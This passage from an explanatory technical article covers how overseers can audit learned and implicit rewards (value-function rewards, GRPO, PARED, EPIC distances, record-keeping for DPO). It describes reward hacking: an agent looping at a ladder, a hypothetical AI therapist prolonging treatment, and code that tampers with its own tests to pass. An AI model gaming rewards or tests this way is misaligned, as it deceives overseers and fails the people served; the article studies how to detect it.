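An agent that keeps heading for the goal completes a circuit in 17 steps on average and earns a true reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step. Under the learned reward, it earns 2.1 per step, while staying in the second state earns 16.8 per step. An agent that optimizes the learned reward therefore stays in the second state forever and loses 1 unit of true reward per step, which is the worst possible outcome. With these numbers, the agent still stays there if the learned reward is 87% true reward and 13% value.

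Potential shaping would have been harmless because it subtracts the value of each state when the agent leaves. A reward equal to the value function lacks this subtraction, so the agent can collect the same credit repeatedly. Marklund and colleagues note that a reward equal to the optimal advantage would preserve the best policy, but they cite experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents trained on approximate advantages did poorly.

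The problem has appeared in practice. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder to reach a key. A reward model trained on human feedback gave high scores for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top. Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist whose reward model favours getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise.

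A chatbot has little chance to linger like this when its complete answer is scored once, but it has more when a reward model scores each step of a long task. An overseer can't conclude from a step's high score that the step was an end in itself. One check is to change only what the step leads to, for example by showing the reward model the same ladder with the key visibly gone. If the score falls, the model was scoring what the step leads to, and the overseer has been reading a value function. If the score stays high, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have failed to detect the change.

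### When the reward is a program

Developers often avoid learned reward models when a program can check the answer, for example by running code against its tests. Many also do without a value network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO, a training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If two of eight answers pass, the average score is 0.25, so the passing answers count as 0.75 better than expected and the others as 0.25 worse.

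An overseer can read such a program line by line and may notice that it would also reward code that edits its own tests. This is a clear improvement on a neural network's opaque score. But the training leaves no value network for computing what the policy's own estimates imply, and the program doesn't show what the policy learned.

The implicit reward offers a partial check if training included a KL penalty and the developer kept the reference model. When the program gives 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the best policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer to a prompt by the same factor. Suppose training multiplied the probability of an honest solution by 10 and the probability of one that tampers with the tests by 1,000. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards differ by 0.46. The program scores both solutions equally, so its reward can't explain the difference, and the overseer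 would know to investigate it. The cause might be innocent, since GRPO reinforces only the answers it happens to sample. Without a KL penalty, the check fails, because any division of probability among passing answers is equally good.

### Restricting the reward to named features

Another approach makes the learned reward simple enough to read. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) proposes PARED, a method that infers a reward from examples of good responses. PARED describes each response by eight numbers, which cover helpfulness, harmlessness, length and the mix of topics. A simple classifier then learns to tell the examples from the policy's own responses using those numbers, their squares and their products. The classifier has 44 coefficients, which anyone can read, and its score is the reward.

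This helped the researchers find a fault. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on examples written for adults or for children, keeping the classifier fixed. The coefficients on length were positive for both audiences, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training. By the end, the reward ranked an example above one of the policy's responses only about 8% of the time. When the researchers instead kept refitting the classifier to the policy's latest responses, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. A judge model then compared each version with the original model. Excluding ties, it preferred the refitted version 85.8% of the time and the fixed-reward version 58.1% of the time.

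DPO reached 82.0% from the same starting point, so on this task a readable reward didn't require worse results. This evidence is limited because the examples came from another language model and a single model judged the responses. With Gemma 3, PARED also did worse than training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores (61.8% versus 75.9%).

The readable coefficients also give only a limited account of an objective. PARED can detect only what its features measure, so a preference for flattery would appear as helpfulness, length or nothing at all. Another language model supplies the helpfulness score, so that feature is partly opaque despite its familiar name. Refitting keeps changing the reward, which becomes less informative as the policy comes to resemble the examples. An overseer who read only the final classifier would therefore learn little about what drove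 the training.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An overseer could compare two versions of a reward model, or a reward model with a policy's implicit reward, using a distance that ignores potential shaping and scale, such as Skalse and Abate's. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced an older one, EPIC, which first converts each reward to a standard form that removes any potential shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for exact opposites.

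When a reward model scores complete responses, potential shaping adds the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt, so subtracting each prompt's average score removes it. Suppose one reward model gives 1 to a good recipe, 0 to a bad one, 1 to refusing a request for a weapon and 0 to helping. A second gives the same four responses 1, 0, 6 and 5. The raw scores have a correlation of 0.2, which would give a distance of 0.63. Subtracting each prompt's average leaves 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for both models, so the distance is 0. The same calculation lets an overseer compare an explicit reward model with β log(π/π_ref) without knowing the prompt terms or β.

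EPIC has weaknesses in tasks with many steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that its first stage evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their scores are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type guarantees that two rewards a small distance apart lead to similarly good policies. For example, suppose half of all replacement engines arrive faulty. Two rewards both give 100 for a sound engine and −100 for a faulty one, but one adds 1 for each replacement and the other subtracts 1. The distance between them is small because the large terms dominate the correlation. However, those terms cancel on average, so one reward favours replacement and the other opposes it.

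Ignoring scale can also hide a difference. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes changes of scale as preserving the best policy, which is correct for an ordinary agent. But for a model trained with a KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β and lets the policy move further from the reference model. The impossibility result of Lamparth and colleagues also applies to a distance computed on a fixed set of responses, so the comparison should include responses from the policies that each reward produces.

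### What to keep when the reward is implicit

A developer who prefers DPO can recover much of what an explicit reward model offers by keeping the right files, most importantly the exact reference model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters is about 16 gigabytes, so storage is rarely a good reason to delete it. The prompt format matters too, because the same response can have a different probability under a different template.

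If training has several rounds, each starting from the previous round's model, the developer should keep every intermediate model. After two rounds with rewards r₁ and r₂,

log(π₂/π₀) = r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂, up to a term for each prompt.

The first and last models give only this sum. An overseer would also need the model in between to tell whether the safety round undid part of the helpfulness round.

Developers should keep different records for other methods. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, SimPO defines its reward from the average log-probability of a response's tokens and uses no reference model, so the developer should record the formula and its settings. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so the developer should keep those labels instead of the comparisons that DPO uses. For GRPO with a programmatic reward, the developer should keep the exact version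 of the program, the environment it ran in, and the sampled answers with their scores. For PARED, the developer should save every refitted classifier.

As a further safeguard, a developer who keeps the preference data can train an explicit reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting model, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments. If this is done before DPO, overseers can test the reward model in advance and may find faults in the data, such as a preference for long answers, that DPO would also learn. The explicit model wouldn't be the policy's objective. After training, it would mainly be useful for comparison with the implicit reward. If the two rank reworded versions of an answer differently, the policy has probably learned the wording instead of the meaning.

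The developer should keep some human comparisons out of training and also collect new ones on responses from the finished policy. The new comparisons test the implicit reward on the outputs that optimization favoured, where an error in the reward does the most harm.
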